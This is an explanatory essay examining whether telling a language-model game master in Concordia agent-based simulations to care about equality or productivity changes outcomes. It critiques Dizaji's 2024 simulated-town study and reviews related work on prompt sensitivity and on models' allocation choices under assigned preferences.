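# Whether a language-model game master's stated social preferences steer the outcomes of a simulated society

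## Game masters, stated preferences and the measurement of outcomes

Agent-based modelling is a method for studying how the behaviour of many individuals produces collective outcomes, such as a price, a norm or a distribution of wealth. The researcher writes a program in which simulated individuals (agents) interact, then examines the state of the society at the end. For decades, researchers wrote every agent's behaviour by hand, as rules or equations. A large language model can generate that behaviour instead. Each agent is represented by a short biography and a store of memories in plain English. At every turn, the program uses text drawn from these to prompt the model for the agent's next action.

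When simulated agents can attempt anything, no table of rules can list every result, such as what follows when "Alice tries to talk Bob down to half price". Some simulations therefore also use a language model to decide what happens. This model is called the game master, after the player in Dungeons & Dragons who narrates the setting and rules on what the other players' characters manage to do. It takes instructions in English, so an experimenter can add a sentence saying that it cares about equality in the society, or about productivity. Dizaji (2024) did this with a simulated town in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*. An instruction telling a model that it cares about some feature of the whole society is a stated social preference. It is hard to establish whether such an instruction changes who ends up with what, because it can affect the final distribution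 only through a long series of generated texts, and much of its effect can be lost along the way.

### One step of the loop

The town runs on Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes four duties of its game master. It keeps the state of the world consistent, tells the agents what they can observe, decides what their actions lead to, and resolves conflicts between actions. Part of the world's state is loose narrative in the game master's memory. The rest consists of grounded variables, which are quantities the simulation records explicitly, such as coins, houses or votes. The researcher can get firm numbers at the end only from these variables.

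One of the library's example worlds is a market for magic beans. Suppose Alice has 10 coins, Bob has a bag of beans and no money, and it is Alice's turn. The game master first updates its description of the world and sends Alice the part she would know, that she has 10 coins and Bob is at his stall. Then it prompts her for an action. The language model uses Alice's memories and this observation to write "Alice offers Bob 6 coins for the beans."

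So far this is only an attempt. The game master now assembles its own context, which includes everyone's location and belongings and any standing instructions from the experimenter. It reasons through several written steps and then writes an event statement, the sentence that determines what happened: "Bob took the 6 coins and gave Alice the beans." Ordinary program code updates the grounded variables to match, so that Alice has 4 coins and the beans and Bob has 6 coins. If Alice had offered 15 coins, more than she had, the same code could have blocked the deal. Bob receives an observation of the sale. The game master checks whether the simulation should end and, if not, turns to the next agent. A run is one complete simulation.

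A game master's stated preference can affect the outcome when it writes the event statement. Given the same offer, it could have written that Bob held out for 8 coins, that he turned Alice away, or that he took pity on her and gave her half the bag. Each is a plausible continuation of the story, and each leaves Alice and Bob with different amounts. How much a preference can change depends on how the designer built the world. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of Concordia in which the game master, like an agent, is built from interchangeable components. The designer can let it invent events freely or keep it close to hard-coded rules. If code sets every price and tax, the game master has almost no decisions left that a stated preference for equality could influence.

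"Decides" and "cares" are shorthand here. The model continues a text, and the program treats the continuation as fact. The set-up requires only that the word "equality" in the prompt makes some continuations more likely than others, not that the model wants an equal society.

### From the sentence to the final distribution

The sentence stating the game master's preferences can fail to affect the outcome at three points. It may not change the game master's decisions, the changed decisions may not change what the agents do, and the agents' new behaviour may not show up in the final holdings.

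The game master may lose the instruction while processing a scene. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) ran 200 short Concordia simulations with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One character made an ambiguous remark, the other had to act on it, and the game master had to work out the effects. When the model graded how well those effects fitted the scenario and the action, the average never rose above 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one case they traced, the game master's context contained a character's belief, but the game master left it out when condensing the scene into an event statement and then generated effects that did not fit the scene. A preference for equality could be lost in the same way. The evidence is limited, because it comes from one weak 2024 model that graded its own output, with two human annotators checking the grades. A current model would probably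 do better, but Concordia includes the condensing step whichever model runs it.

The agents may also fail to react. They ordinarily see only the observations that the game master sends them, not the sentence stating its preferences. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, rebuilt three classic psychology experiments in Concordia and found that their agents did not reliably treat $200 as a lot of money or $5 as a little until the researchers wrote this into the agents' memories. Agents this insensitive to amounts might not change their behaviour even if the game master taxed the rich heavily. Agents can also react in a way that undermines the outcome the game master prefers. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), who trained a tax-setting neural network in a simulated economy in *The AI Economist*, describe the standard difficulty that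 taxes to pay for redistribution discourage work, perhaps most among the most skilled, which leaves less to redistribute.

Even a real change in the game master's behaviour may leave the distribution of outcomes about the same. If agents begin with very different skills or plots of land, a few favourable rulings in the market will not close the gap. A ruling in a poor agent's favour may also later drive away one of that agent's trading partners.

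Compliance means that the game master's decisions change in the direction of its stated preference. An outcome effect means that the society's final state changes in that direction. A game master that settles every disputed trade for the poorer party complies, whatever happens to inequality afterwards. A society can become more equal even if the game master ignores its instruction, because the poorest agent was lucky or because the instruction's wording leaked into the agents' observations and led them to share. Final holdings alone cannot distinguish these cases. That requires a record of the game master's decisions on each turn, compared with its decisions without the instruction.

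### Scoring the final society

Inequality needs a number, and the usual one is the Gini coefficient. It takes the gap between every pair of agents, averages the gaps, and divides by twice the average holding. For N agents with holdings x₁ to x_N:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2N \sum_i x_i}$$

The result is 0 when everyone has the same. When one agent has everything it is (N−1)/N, which is close to 1 in a country but only 0.83 in a simulation with six agents. For this reason Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, stretch the scale before turning it over:

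$$\text{eq} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}$$

The equality index runs from 0 (one agent owns everything) to 1 (all own the same amount) for any number of agents. Productivity is the sum of all incomes. Multiplying the two gives a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's results into one score for the society.

If six agents finish with 40, 30, 20, 10, 10 and 10 coins, the differences within their fifteen pairs add up to 220. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 440, and the denominator is 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440. The Gini coefficient is 0.306, the equality index is 1 − 1.2 × 0.306 = 0.633, and the welfare score is 0.633 × 120 = 76. A second society in which all six agents hold 12 coins has a Gini coefficient of 0 and a welfare score of 72.

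| Measure | 40, 30, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 12 each |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (total coins) | 120 | 72 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.31 | 0 |
| Equality index | 0.63 | 1 |
| Equality × productivity | 76 | 72 |
| Coins of the poorest agent | 10 | 12 |

The first society is far better on productivity, and the second is far better on equality. The first also scores slightly higher on the product of the two measures, but the equal society would overtake it, with a score of 78, if each agent had 13 coins. The second society is better under a rule based only on the poorest agents, which Zheng and colleagues list among the alternatives. So an instruction to care about "equality" that doesn't say how much productivity may be given up for it leaves open which of quite different societies the game master should bring about.

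The equality index also ignores the total number of coins. Six agents with one coin each get a perfect score of 1. A game master could reach that score by ruining everyone, and this would look like a success in a study that reported only the index, so studies have to report the total alongside it. The version of the index also matters. Without the stretching factor, the first society's equality is 0.69 instead of 0.63 and its welfare score rises from 76 to 83, even though the distribution of coins is unchanged.

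### What it takes to call the steering reliable

A stated preference reliably steers a simulated society if the game master follows it, the outcome shifts in the stated direction, and both results hold across repeated runs, other models and other wordings of the preference.

The first requirement is repeated runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a simulation study of hostility between groups, warns that even fixed random seeds do not reproduce the same sequence of events, so it compares distributions over ten runs per condition. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work and uses thirty. If the stated preference has no effect, a single run with the equality instruction will still come out more equal than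 a single run with the productivity instruction about half the time. Five independent pairs of runs would all point the expected way by chance only one time in 32.

Twenty runs can be too few to detect a modest effect. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reimplemented a simulation in which 24 agents gradually settle on one of two letters as a shared name. They ran each of several defensible readings of the original description twenty times. The share of runs that settled on a particular letter varied between 0.30 and 0.55, and none of those figures was distinguishable from chance. In a further test, the prompt addressed the model as a player in the game instead of an outside observer. The share rose from 0.35 to 1.00, and the agents agreed three times as fast.

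*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to test several wordings. In its experiments, pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The presentation of the agents' strategic persona varied while its content stayed the same. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98% under a plain version to 23% under a more descriptive one, across thirty runs each. The largest gap between any two formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but under 8 for a DeepSeek model, so one model's result is little help in predicting another's. The GPT-5.2 gap averaged 27 points against pre-programmed opponents but grew to 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, whereas the DeepSeek gap shrank. None of these agents was a game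 master, but a game master's stated preference is also text in a prompt. Its effect on isolated rulings would be a poor guide to its effect on a society of agents who react to those rulings and to each other.

Some simulations are less fragile. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) tested the prompts of a simulated epidemic and concluded that its results were robust. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), also in epidemiology, had mixed results. It compared 224 simulated people under two housing conditions and tested whether the difference kept its direction when the prompt was paraphrased. For public drug injection, the direction held in 100% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For overdoses, it held in 100% with DeepSeek v3.2, 49% with Claude and 32% with GPT-OSS-120B. The measure is strict, since it counts a move from no difference to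 a slight one as a mismatch, but the results still vary widely between outcomes and models. Robustness has to be shown case by case, and published descriptions often make that difficult. In a review of 28 simulations, Downes and colleagues found none that fully specified its main call to the language model.

The equality run and the productivity run also need to have the same laws, agents and starting wealth. Otherwise, nobody can tell which difference produced the result. Even the setting can affect how agents behave. Matyas and colleagues at first had all their agents begin the day in a library, which was meant to be neutral. The library nudged the agents into acting as academic researchers, and they raised objections about research ethics instead of reacting to the task.

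Holding everything else fixed is harder than copying the prompt and swapping one word, because models also react to rewording itself. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, the answer changed in 14.1%, so the apparent sensitivity to gender was about the same as the sensitivity to rewording. The same method did confirm a clear gender bias in a different task, matching biographies to occupations. For a game master, this means that outcomes under the equality and productivity conditions have to differ by more than outcomes under two paraphrases of the same preference. The design should also include a condition with no stated preference, to show how the model divides things by default. Without it, there is no way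 to tell whether both instructions changed the outcome or only one did.

The second reason is that a language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) varied the price of forty grocery products and had GPT-4o-mini play the customer. When the shelf price changed, the model also changed the price the customer remembered paying last time and the price of the competing brand. As the price went up, simulated demand rose before it fell, whereas demand fell steadily in a survey of about a thousand people. Telling the model how the experiment worked improved the results with every model they tried.

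A game master has far more to fill in than a shopper does, because it describes the whole world. If it is told that it cares about equality, it may describe a town with kinder neighbours and better harvests from the start. These differences between conditions would change the final distribution, even though they arose before the game master ruled on any trade. It is therefore safest to make starting wealth, skills, prices and laws grounded variables, which are identical in every condition and which the game master cannot change. The stated preference can then affect only the decisions the experimenter meant to leave open.

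## The simulated town whose game master cared about equality or productivity

Dizaji's town has six inhabitants. Alice, Bob and Ellen are experts, who start with a high level of house-building skill, and Charlie, Dorothy and Jim are novices, who start with a low one. All six trade wood, stone and iron and use them to build houses. A red house takes wood and stone, a blue house takes wood and iron, and a green house takes stone and iron. The agents can also trade finished houses and building skill, so a novice can pay an expert to become a better builder.

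The town is compared with a second simulation, in which small neural networks play the same kinds of roles and learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). This second simulation extends the AI Economist, the simulated economy in which Zheng and colleagues trained a tax-setter. Dizaji tried to make the Concordia town as similar to the trained version as possible, but describes the economic rules in detail only for the trained version. In that version, agents need a minimum level of skill to build. Experts always have it, and novices start without it. A novice can buy houses from an expert, which brings in some income straight away, or can buy enough units of skill to pass the minimum and start building, which pays more. Experts keep all their skill when they sell it to novices. Building requires labour, unlike trading.

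The paper's main question is which form of government gives agents the most reason to learn to build. The game master's preference is a second variable in studying that question, which explains much about how Dizaji presents the results.

In the Concordia half, one component of the game master keeps track of every agent's inventory, skill, houses, trades, votes and taxes. When a simulation starts, this component takes two settings: the type of government and a "social reward function", which is either Equality or Productivity. A programmer can change the stated preference by changing one word in the code, and can leave the agents, their skills and their materials unchanged. That is a cleaner change than rewriting a prompt by hand. But the language model responds only to text, so the effect depends on how the code words the setting as a sentence, and on how much the game master controls.

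### Three ways to spend the taxes

The game master sets each agent's taxes under all three forms of government. The taxes fund the supply of wood, stone and iron, and the governments differ in who chooses among these materials.

| Governing system | Who sets the taxes | Who ranks the materials for investment |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Libertarian | Game master | Each agent, for its own taxes |
| Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian | Game master | The agents, by a vote that the game master counts |
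| Full-Utilitarian | Game master | Game master |

Each voter picks one of the six possible rankings of the three materials. In the trained version, the program combines the votes by the Borda method, which gives a material points for its place in each ranking, for instance two for first, one for second and none for third. Suppose the three experts rank wood first, stone second and iron third. Two novices prefer iron, then stone, then wood, and the last novice prefers stone, then iron, then wood. Wood gets 6 points, stone 7 and iron 5, so stone wins even though only one agent ranked it first.

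With the same opinions and a tax of 10 coins each, agents in a Full-Libertarian town would put 30 coins into wood, 20 into iron and 10 into stone if everyone spent their whole tax on their favourite. A Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian town would favour stone. In a Full-Utilitarian town, the agents' opinions have no formal weight, and the game master could put iron first for its own reasons. Dizaji writes that the game master counts the votes in the Concordia version, but does not name the Borda method or explain whether the language model or ordinary code does the arithmetic.

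The government names refer to a scale from individual to central control over public money. A Full-Libertarian government in this town still taxes everybody, and a Full-Utilitarian one is not committed to maximising total welfare, the goal of utilitarians in moral philosophy. A Full-Utilitarian government that cares about equality, one of the experiment's six combinations, is therefore a game master that controls all public spending and is instructed to favour equality.

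### What the game master could do about equality

Dizaji describes the game master as setting taxes to maximise either the agents' productivity or the equality among them. Taxes are a weaker tool for this than they sound, because of where the revenue goes.

If three experts have earned 30 coins each and three novices 10 each, the equality index, which is 1 when everyone has the same, is 0.70. A game master that taxes each expert 10 coins and the novices nothing leaves the experts with 20 each and raises the index to 0.80. In the original AI Economist, the program would then return the 30 coins of revenue in equal shares of 5. The experts would have 25 each, the novices would go from 10 to 15, and the index would be 0.85. In Dizaji's town, the revenue buys materials instead, so the novices (Charlie, Dorothy and Jim) gain only if the extra wood, stone and iron reach them and they can use them.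 The experts (Alice, Bob and Ellen) can turn materials into houses from the start, so a good part of the tax they paid may return to them.

The right policy for a game master told to promote productivity is even less clear. It could lower taxes so that agents keep more of their earnings and have more reason to work, or raise them to pay for the materials that builders need. A researcher would have trouble telling from the tax rates alone whether this game master had followed its instruction.

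The game master in the Full-Utilitarian town has a second tool that the other two governments lack, which is the ranking of materials. It is hard to see how a game master that preferred equality would use it. Each material goes into exactly two of the three types of house, and the rules as Dizaji describes them do not make any type more profitable. Putting wood ahead of iron helps the poor only if they happen to be short of wood, which a game master with a good view of everyone's inventory might notice and act on. No ranking plainly favours equality, and none plainly favours productivity except one that relieves whichever shortage is holding up construction.

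The preference could also have affected outcomes through the game master's rulings, which the list of its official duties leaves out. As in any Concordia world, the game master decides the results of what agents attempt, in addition to setting taxes. If the component that holds the taxes and inventories also includes a line about caring for equality, that line is in the prompt when Charlie haggles with Alice over a blue house, and it could tilt the ruling towards Charlie. The preference might then change who gets what without any change in taxes. Dizaji does not discuss this possibility.

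### What the agents could know

The agents in this town have several components. One describes the current situation, another lists the available actions, and another picks the action that best serves the agent's goal. Others track hunger, thirst and fatigue, or produce a plan. An agent like this could respond to a heavy tax on building by trading more, if the tax appeared in its observations. But it could also overlook the tax among everything else in its prompt, as Matyas and colleagues' agents overlooked the difference between $5 and $200.

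The agents may also have known about the preference directly. The simulation starts from shared memories, which all six agents and the game master hold, and a scenario premise, which goes only into the game master's memory. If the shared memories described a government that cares about equality, Alice might have charged Charlie less because she lived in that sort of town, whatever the game master did. The paper's text places the preference in the game master's component but does not state whether the agents could read it too. If they could, the experiment could not separate the game master's influence from the agents' own response to the description.

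### Six runs and their results

Dizaji paired each of the two preferences with each of the three governing systems, ran each of the six combinations once for ten episodes, and plotted how much the agents built houses, traded houses and traded skill.

When the game master cared about equality, the agents seemed to build more houses and trade more skill under the Full-Utilitarian system than under the other two. When it cared about productivity, they seemed to do more of all three activities under the Full-Libertarian system. Dizaji hedges both findings in the body of the paper with "it seems" and "it looks like", and calls the equality differences only "slightly higher". In the abstract, he claims to be "able to show" that the systems have these effects, but the cautious wording fits the evidence better.

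Dizaji also notes "one incident of hallucination" in the summaries of the six final states, meaning that the language model produced something that did not fit the simulated world. Dizaji does not explain in the discussion what the model invented or how the error affected later events. Each condition was run only once, so a false entry, such as a house that nobody built, could alter the whole result for that combination and even change which system came first. One such error would hardly matter with thirty runs per condition. Dizaji treats the incident as a minor flaw in a simulation that otherwise captures "the essence of the environment". That is a fair judgement of whether Concordia can host such a town, which was a reasonable question in 2024, but it gives less reason to trust the small differences between the curves.

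The ten episodes do not make up for the missing repetitions. Dizaji reports final results "after ten episodes", which suggests one continuing history in which the agents keep their houses, skills and memories. If Bob teaches Dorothy to build in the second episode, she can build in the eight that follow. One lucky early trade can therefore raise the results for the rest of the run, so ten episodes in one town are much less informative than ten separate towns.

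The paper has no second run to check whether the same town, started again with the same settings, would end up somewhere else. Dizaji lists this first among the study's limitations and recommends more simulations for every set of parameters. Convergence seems, in Dizaji's view, not to be a problem for the Concordia runs, but that does not show that a second run would end the same way. In reinforcement learning, convergence means that further training no longer changes the agents' behaviour much. Nobody trains the language model while the town runs, so there is no training that could fail to converge.

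### Comparing governments within a preference

Both findings compare governments. The Full-Utilitarian town was the busiest when the game master's preference was set to equality, and the Full-Libertarian town was the busiest when it was set to productivity. Measuring the effect of the preference requires comparing towns with the same government under equality and under productivity. Dizaji ran all the necessary combinations but plotted the equality and productivity runs in separate figures and never made this comparison in the text.

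The ranking of the governments cannot replace it. The table below uses invented numbers of houses built. In both versions of the productivity runs, the leading systems match those the paper reports.

| Governing system | Equality | Productivity, version A | Productivity, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Libertarian | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Full-Utilitarian | 5 | 7 | 2 |

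The Full-Utilitarian town leads in the equality column, and the Full-Libertarian town leads in both productivity columns. A preference for productivity increases building under every government in version A and reduces it under every government in version B. Because both versions have the same leaders, knowing which system leads under each preference doesn't even show whether a preference for productivity increases or reduces building.

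The change of leader is some evidence that the game master's preference had an effect. If the simulation had no randomness and the preference had no effect, the equality and productivity runs would be identical, so a different leader would prove that the preference had changed something. The case for an effect therefore depends entirely on how easily chance alone could change the governments' ranking.

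Chance could easily produce a result like the one for equality. If neither the government nor the preference mattered, luck would decide which of the three systems came first on each of the three activities. Assuming the activities are independent, there would be 27 equally likely combinations of leaders. In 21 of them (78%), one system leads on at least two activities, as in the equality result. In 3 of them (11%), one system leads on all three, as the Full-Libertarian system does with productivity.

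The 11% is too low an estimate of the chance that one system would lead in all three activities by luck, because the activities are unlikely to be independent. An agent with more skill builds more houses and then has more to sell, and a run in which the model happens to write decisive agents will have more of all three activities. If the three always rose and fell together, one system would lead in all of them every time. The change of leader is also weak evidence, since the leading system would differ between the two preferences two times out of three even if neither preference had any effect.

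This doesn't show that the preference had no effect. The size of the gaps matters as well as their order, because a very large gap would be harder to attribute to luck. But Dizaji describes the equality gaps as slight, gives no figures for the productivity gaps in the discussion, and has no repeated runs to show how large a gap luck usually produces. These six runs therefore give readers little reason to change their view of how likely it is that the stated preference mattered.

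### Houses built are not equality

The reported measures also don't match what the game master was supposed to care about. The plots for the Concordia runs show economic activity, but Dizaji reports neither an equality index nor total income for these runs, so readers cannot tell whether the town with the egalitarian game master ended up more equal.

More building might well have made the town less equal. The trained half of the paper does report scores for productivity, equality and the position of the poorest agent. All three activities go together with higher scores on each measure, except that towns with more building had less equality, both across the three governing systems and across a further set of voting rules.

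The exception is unsurprising given the payment rules of the trained version. When an agent builds a house, only the builder earns income, and at the start only experts can build. Trades of a house or a unit of skill are always between an expert and a novice, and both earn income. Every trade therefore brings money to the poorer half of the town, while building brings money mostly to the richer half until enough novices have learned to build.

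If the Concordia town works in a similar way, the extra building by the egalitarian game master's agents under the Full-Utilitarian government would tend to widen the gap between rich and poor, while their extra trading of skill would tend to narrow it. The activity plots do not show which effect was stronger. Activity is a better proxy for productivity, because all three activities went along with higher total income in the trained version. But this only supports comparing the Full-Libertarian town's income with that of its two neighbours, not with what it would have earned under a game master that cared about equality.

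The paper's appendix has a chart for each run showing the final amount of every item that each agent held, which is the closest thing the paper has to a distribution of wealth. In principle, a reader could compare the equality and productivity charts for each government, which the text does not do, but two problems prevent a firm answer.

One problem is that the index needs a single number for each agent, but an inventory contains several kinds of thing. If Alice ends with two houses and Charlie with six units of wood, they are equally rich when a house is worth three units of wood. When a house is worth ten, Alice has more than three times as much. The choice of prices could decide which town counts as more equal, and Dizaji does not convert the inventories into a common value. Comparing the income from each activity, which Dizaji describes as part of the method, would have avoided this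 problem, but the discussion of the results never breaks that income down by agent.

The other obstacle is the small number of runs. With three governments, there are only three pairs of charts to compare. Even if the preference had no effect, the egalitarian town would be the more equal one in all three pairs one time in eight, so that result, the strongest the data allow, would be only weak evidence of an effect.

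### Why the trained half is not a control

The reinforcement-learning half of the paper has equality and productivity scores, the same three governing systems and a planner that sets taxes, but it can't fill the gap because that planner never had the game master's goals.

Dizaji trained ten societies, one for each pairing of five governing systems with two planner goals. Two of the systems were Full-Libertarian and Full-Utilitarian. The other three were versions of the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system that differed in whose votes counted. An Inclusive government counted everyone's votes, an Arbitrary one counted those of a random half of the agents, and an Extractive one counted those of the wealthiest half.

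One goal was the product of equality and productivity. The other was a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, where an agent's utility $u_i$ rises with its coins $C_i$, falls with its labour, and counts for more the poorer the agent is:

$$\text{welfare} = \sum_i \omega_i u_i, \qquad \omega_i \propto \frac{1}{C_i}$$

In a town where experts have 30 coins and novices 10, a novice's utility counts three times as much as an expert's. Both goals therefore reward the planner for making the town richer and for making sure the poor do well. None of the ten planners pursued only equality or only productivity.

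Comparing the two compromises might still have shown whether the planner's goal matters at all. But Dizaji had only one run for each combination of government and goal, and therefore plotted the average of the two runs for each government. Averaging gives slightly steadier estimates for the governments, which were the main interest, but it hides any difference between the goals.

Even a clear result from these planners would not have carried over to the game master. The paper lists a "Reward Function" for the runs in both halves, but the term means something different in each. The trained planner receives the change in social welfare as its reward at every step, and training adjusts its network over thousands of episodes to increase the total. If a tax backfires, the reward drops and the planner gradually learns to avoid that tax. The game master receives only a word or a sentence, with no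 score and no practice, and has to work out from general knowledge which taxes would make this particular town more equal.

The results of the two halves also differ on the question they share. Dizaji's main measure for the trained agents is the ratio of houses built to either houses traded or skill traded, and both ratios were highest under the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system. In the Concordia town, that system did not rank highest with either preference. Dizaji acknowledges "some discrepancies", and the choice of measures may account for part of them. A town that builds six houses and trades two has a ratio of 3, while a town that builds ten and trades ten has a ratio of 1 despite building and trading more. Because the trained half is measured by ratios and the Concordia half by levels, they could rank the same three towns differently without contradicting each other. For the same reason,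 the trained half can't confirm the Concordia result.

Earlier work in the same series is a further reason for caution. AutocurriculaLab, the research project under which Dizaji works, summarises a 2023 study that used the same three governing systems in an earlier extension of the AI Economist. In that study, the Full-Libertarian system had lower equality but higher productivity, and the poorest agent was better off. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) repeats the conclusion that prosperity is higher and equality lower under the libertarian government. In the trained half of the November 2024 paper, however, the Full-Utilitarian system scores highest on all three measures. Both results can be right, because the newer economy includes trade in houses and skill. But the productivity ranking reversed when the rules of the economy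 changed, even though the basic framework and the author were the same. A ranking from single runs of a language-model town, whose rules are partly in English and open to the model's interpretation, is likely to be at least as fragile.

### The model, the wording and later work

Dizaji's description of the town does not name the language model that played the game master and the agents, which anyone repeating the Concordia experiment would need to know. The choice of model matters because different models reacted very differently to the same change of wording in Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma games. The model used in the town dates from 2024 or earlier. A current one would probably be better at keeping track of the inventories and thinking through the effects of a tax. It might therefore follow a stated preference more effectively, but that can't be judged from the 2024 runs.

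The wording of the preference is uncertain too, because the discussion does not quote the sentence that the game master received. The paper describes the preference as a reward function called Equality or Productivity, as a criterion for taxes that maximise one or the other, and as something the government "cares about". A language model could treat these as quite different instructions. A game master that must maximise equality has a reason to tax the experts down to the novices' level even if building stops, whereas one that cares about equality can weigh it against prosperity. The discussion also does not compare the taxes that the game master set under the two preferences, although the tracking component recorded them. Those records would have been the most direct evidence of whether the game master followed its stated preference. Without the comparison, the paper can't show that the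 preference affected the game master's decisions at all.

Dizaji posted the paper on 21 November 2024, and its public listing shows no revised version. AutocurriculaLab's website describes the earlier reinforcement-learning studies and mentions generative agents only as a planned way to simulate how social institutions emerge. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the town or of the comparison between equality and productivity.

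Running such simulations has since become easier. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced the release of the code for a web application that lets people set up Concordia simulations without programming. According to the university, the application can run a simulation many times in a batch and export the combined results in one table. It can automatically vary the number of steps and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A researcher would still have to recreate the town's rules for taxes, votes and skill, and set up the egalitarian and productivity-minded game masters as separate simulations. Thirty runs of each of the six combinations would produce 180 towns, compared with Dizaji's six.

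## Single allocation choices under an assigned preference

The simplest way to test whether a model told to care about equality divides things more equally is to ask it for a single allocation. A prompt describes who could get what, tells the model what it cares about, and asks for one decision. Nobody reacts to the decision, so it is also the outcome, and the test measures only whether the model follows the preference it was given. This is harder to measure in a simulated town, where many other events also affect who gets what.

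### Games with a fair, an efficient and a selfish choice

The economist John Horton ran an early version of this test in 2023 on now-obsolete GPT-3 models. He took the games from *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002), which used them to measure how people weigh fairness, the total payoff and their own gain. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model.

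The model played person B, who chose between two ways to pay B and another player, A. One version of the model had no stated preference. The other three were told "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff". Each version played six games, 100 times per game.

| Left option | Right option | Fairness | Total payoff | Own payoff |
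|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 400, B 600 | A 700, B 300 | Left | Tie | Left |
| A 400, B 400 | A 750, B 375 | Left | Right | Left |
| A 800, B 200 | A 0, B 0 | Right | Left | Left |

The first row is the example Horton and colleagues use to explain the format. The other two rows are games from the experiment, with the payoffs Charness and Rabin published.

The models nearly always chose as instructed. The main exception was the game in the last row, where DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not choose the right-hand option when told to care only about fairness. That option leaves both players with nothing, and every human subject in the original experiment rejected it, so most people would call the two models' choice sensible. A game master would face the same choice whenever the only way to make a town more equal was to make it poorer, and models evidently differ in whether they would do so.

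A choice that fits an instruction may not be due to it. In the first two games in the table, the fair option, left, also pays B more. Llama-3-70B played rather selfishly when it had no stated preference, so it would tend to choose left in both games anyway, and a fairness instruction could appear to work there even if it had no effect. The other three models leaned towards the larger total by default, so it is similarly hard to tell whether the efficiency instruction affected their choices.

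In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on the OpenAI models of the time, up to GPT-4. They assigned the models preferences in a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. The models were poor at following an instruction to be altruistic, and Fan and colleagues concluded that the models struggled with uncommon preferences. The models in both studies are now out of date. The contrast between the studies is still a reason not to treat following stated preferences as a single ability, since a model can handle self-interest and fail at altruism in the same game.

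### Dividing goods between other people

In those games the model is one of the players being paid, whereas a game master divides things among others. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 do the same. In one problem, the model assigns three indivisible goods to two people, here called Alice and Bob, and may leave goods unassigned. Alice values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Bob values them at 35, 40 and 25.

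| Alice gets | Bob gets | Their payoffs | Total | Gap | Equality × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | 110 | 20 | 90 |
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 | 85 | 5 | 80 |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

With two people, the equality index is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between their payoffs to the total. Multiplying the index by the total gives the total minus the gap, which is twice the poorer person's payoff. The second row scores highest on this measure. Exact equality, in the last row, requires throwing away the good that Bob likes best, and it leaves both people with less than they would get in the row above.

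Hosseini and Khanna told each model that it "cares" about a particular goal, wording close to that used in Dizaji's town. They asked for an allocation 100 times per problem. The table shows how often each model reached its assigned goal in the Alice and Bob problem.

| Model | Told it cares about equality: chose 35, 35 | Told it cares about total value: chose 80, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 96% |
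| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9% | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1% | 99% |

Across four problems, GPT-4o chose the equal allocation about 17% of the time when told to care about equality, and the other models averaged below 4%. Replacing "you care about" with an explicit objective made little difference overall.

The equality measure is so strict that a model would still fail after moving from 80 and 40 to 45 and 40, even though that change removes most of the inequality. If a game master made the same change in a town, it would count as a success on the equality index, so these percentages probably understate how far an instruction can shift a distribution.

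The near-perfect scores for total value are weak evidence that the instruction changed the models' choices, because the models already tended to favor total value without it. When the prompt requested only "an allocation", or the "most desirable" one, every model most often chose the allocation with the highest total in this problem and two others.

In the main part of the study, the models had no assigned preference and had to find the fairest allocation in ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. People minimised inequality in 30.7% of their answers and the models in 6.5% to 8.5%. In one problem, the planner could leave three people with 45 each or with 48, 60 and 52. About a third of the human subjects chose the equal payoffs, even though everyone gets more under the other allocation. GPT-4o chose the equal payoffs once in 100 attempts, and the other models never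 did.

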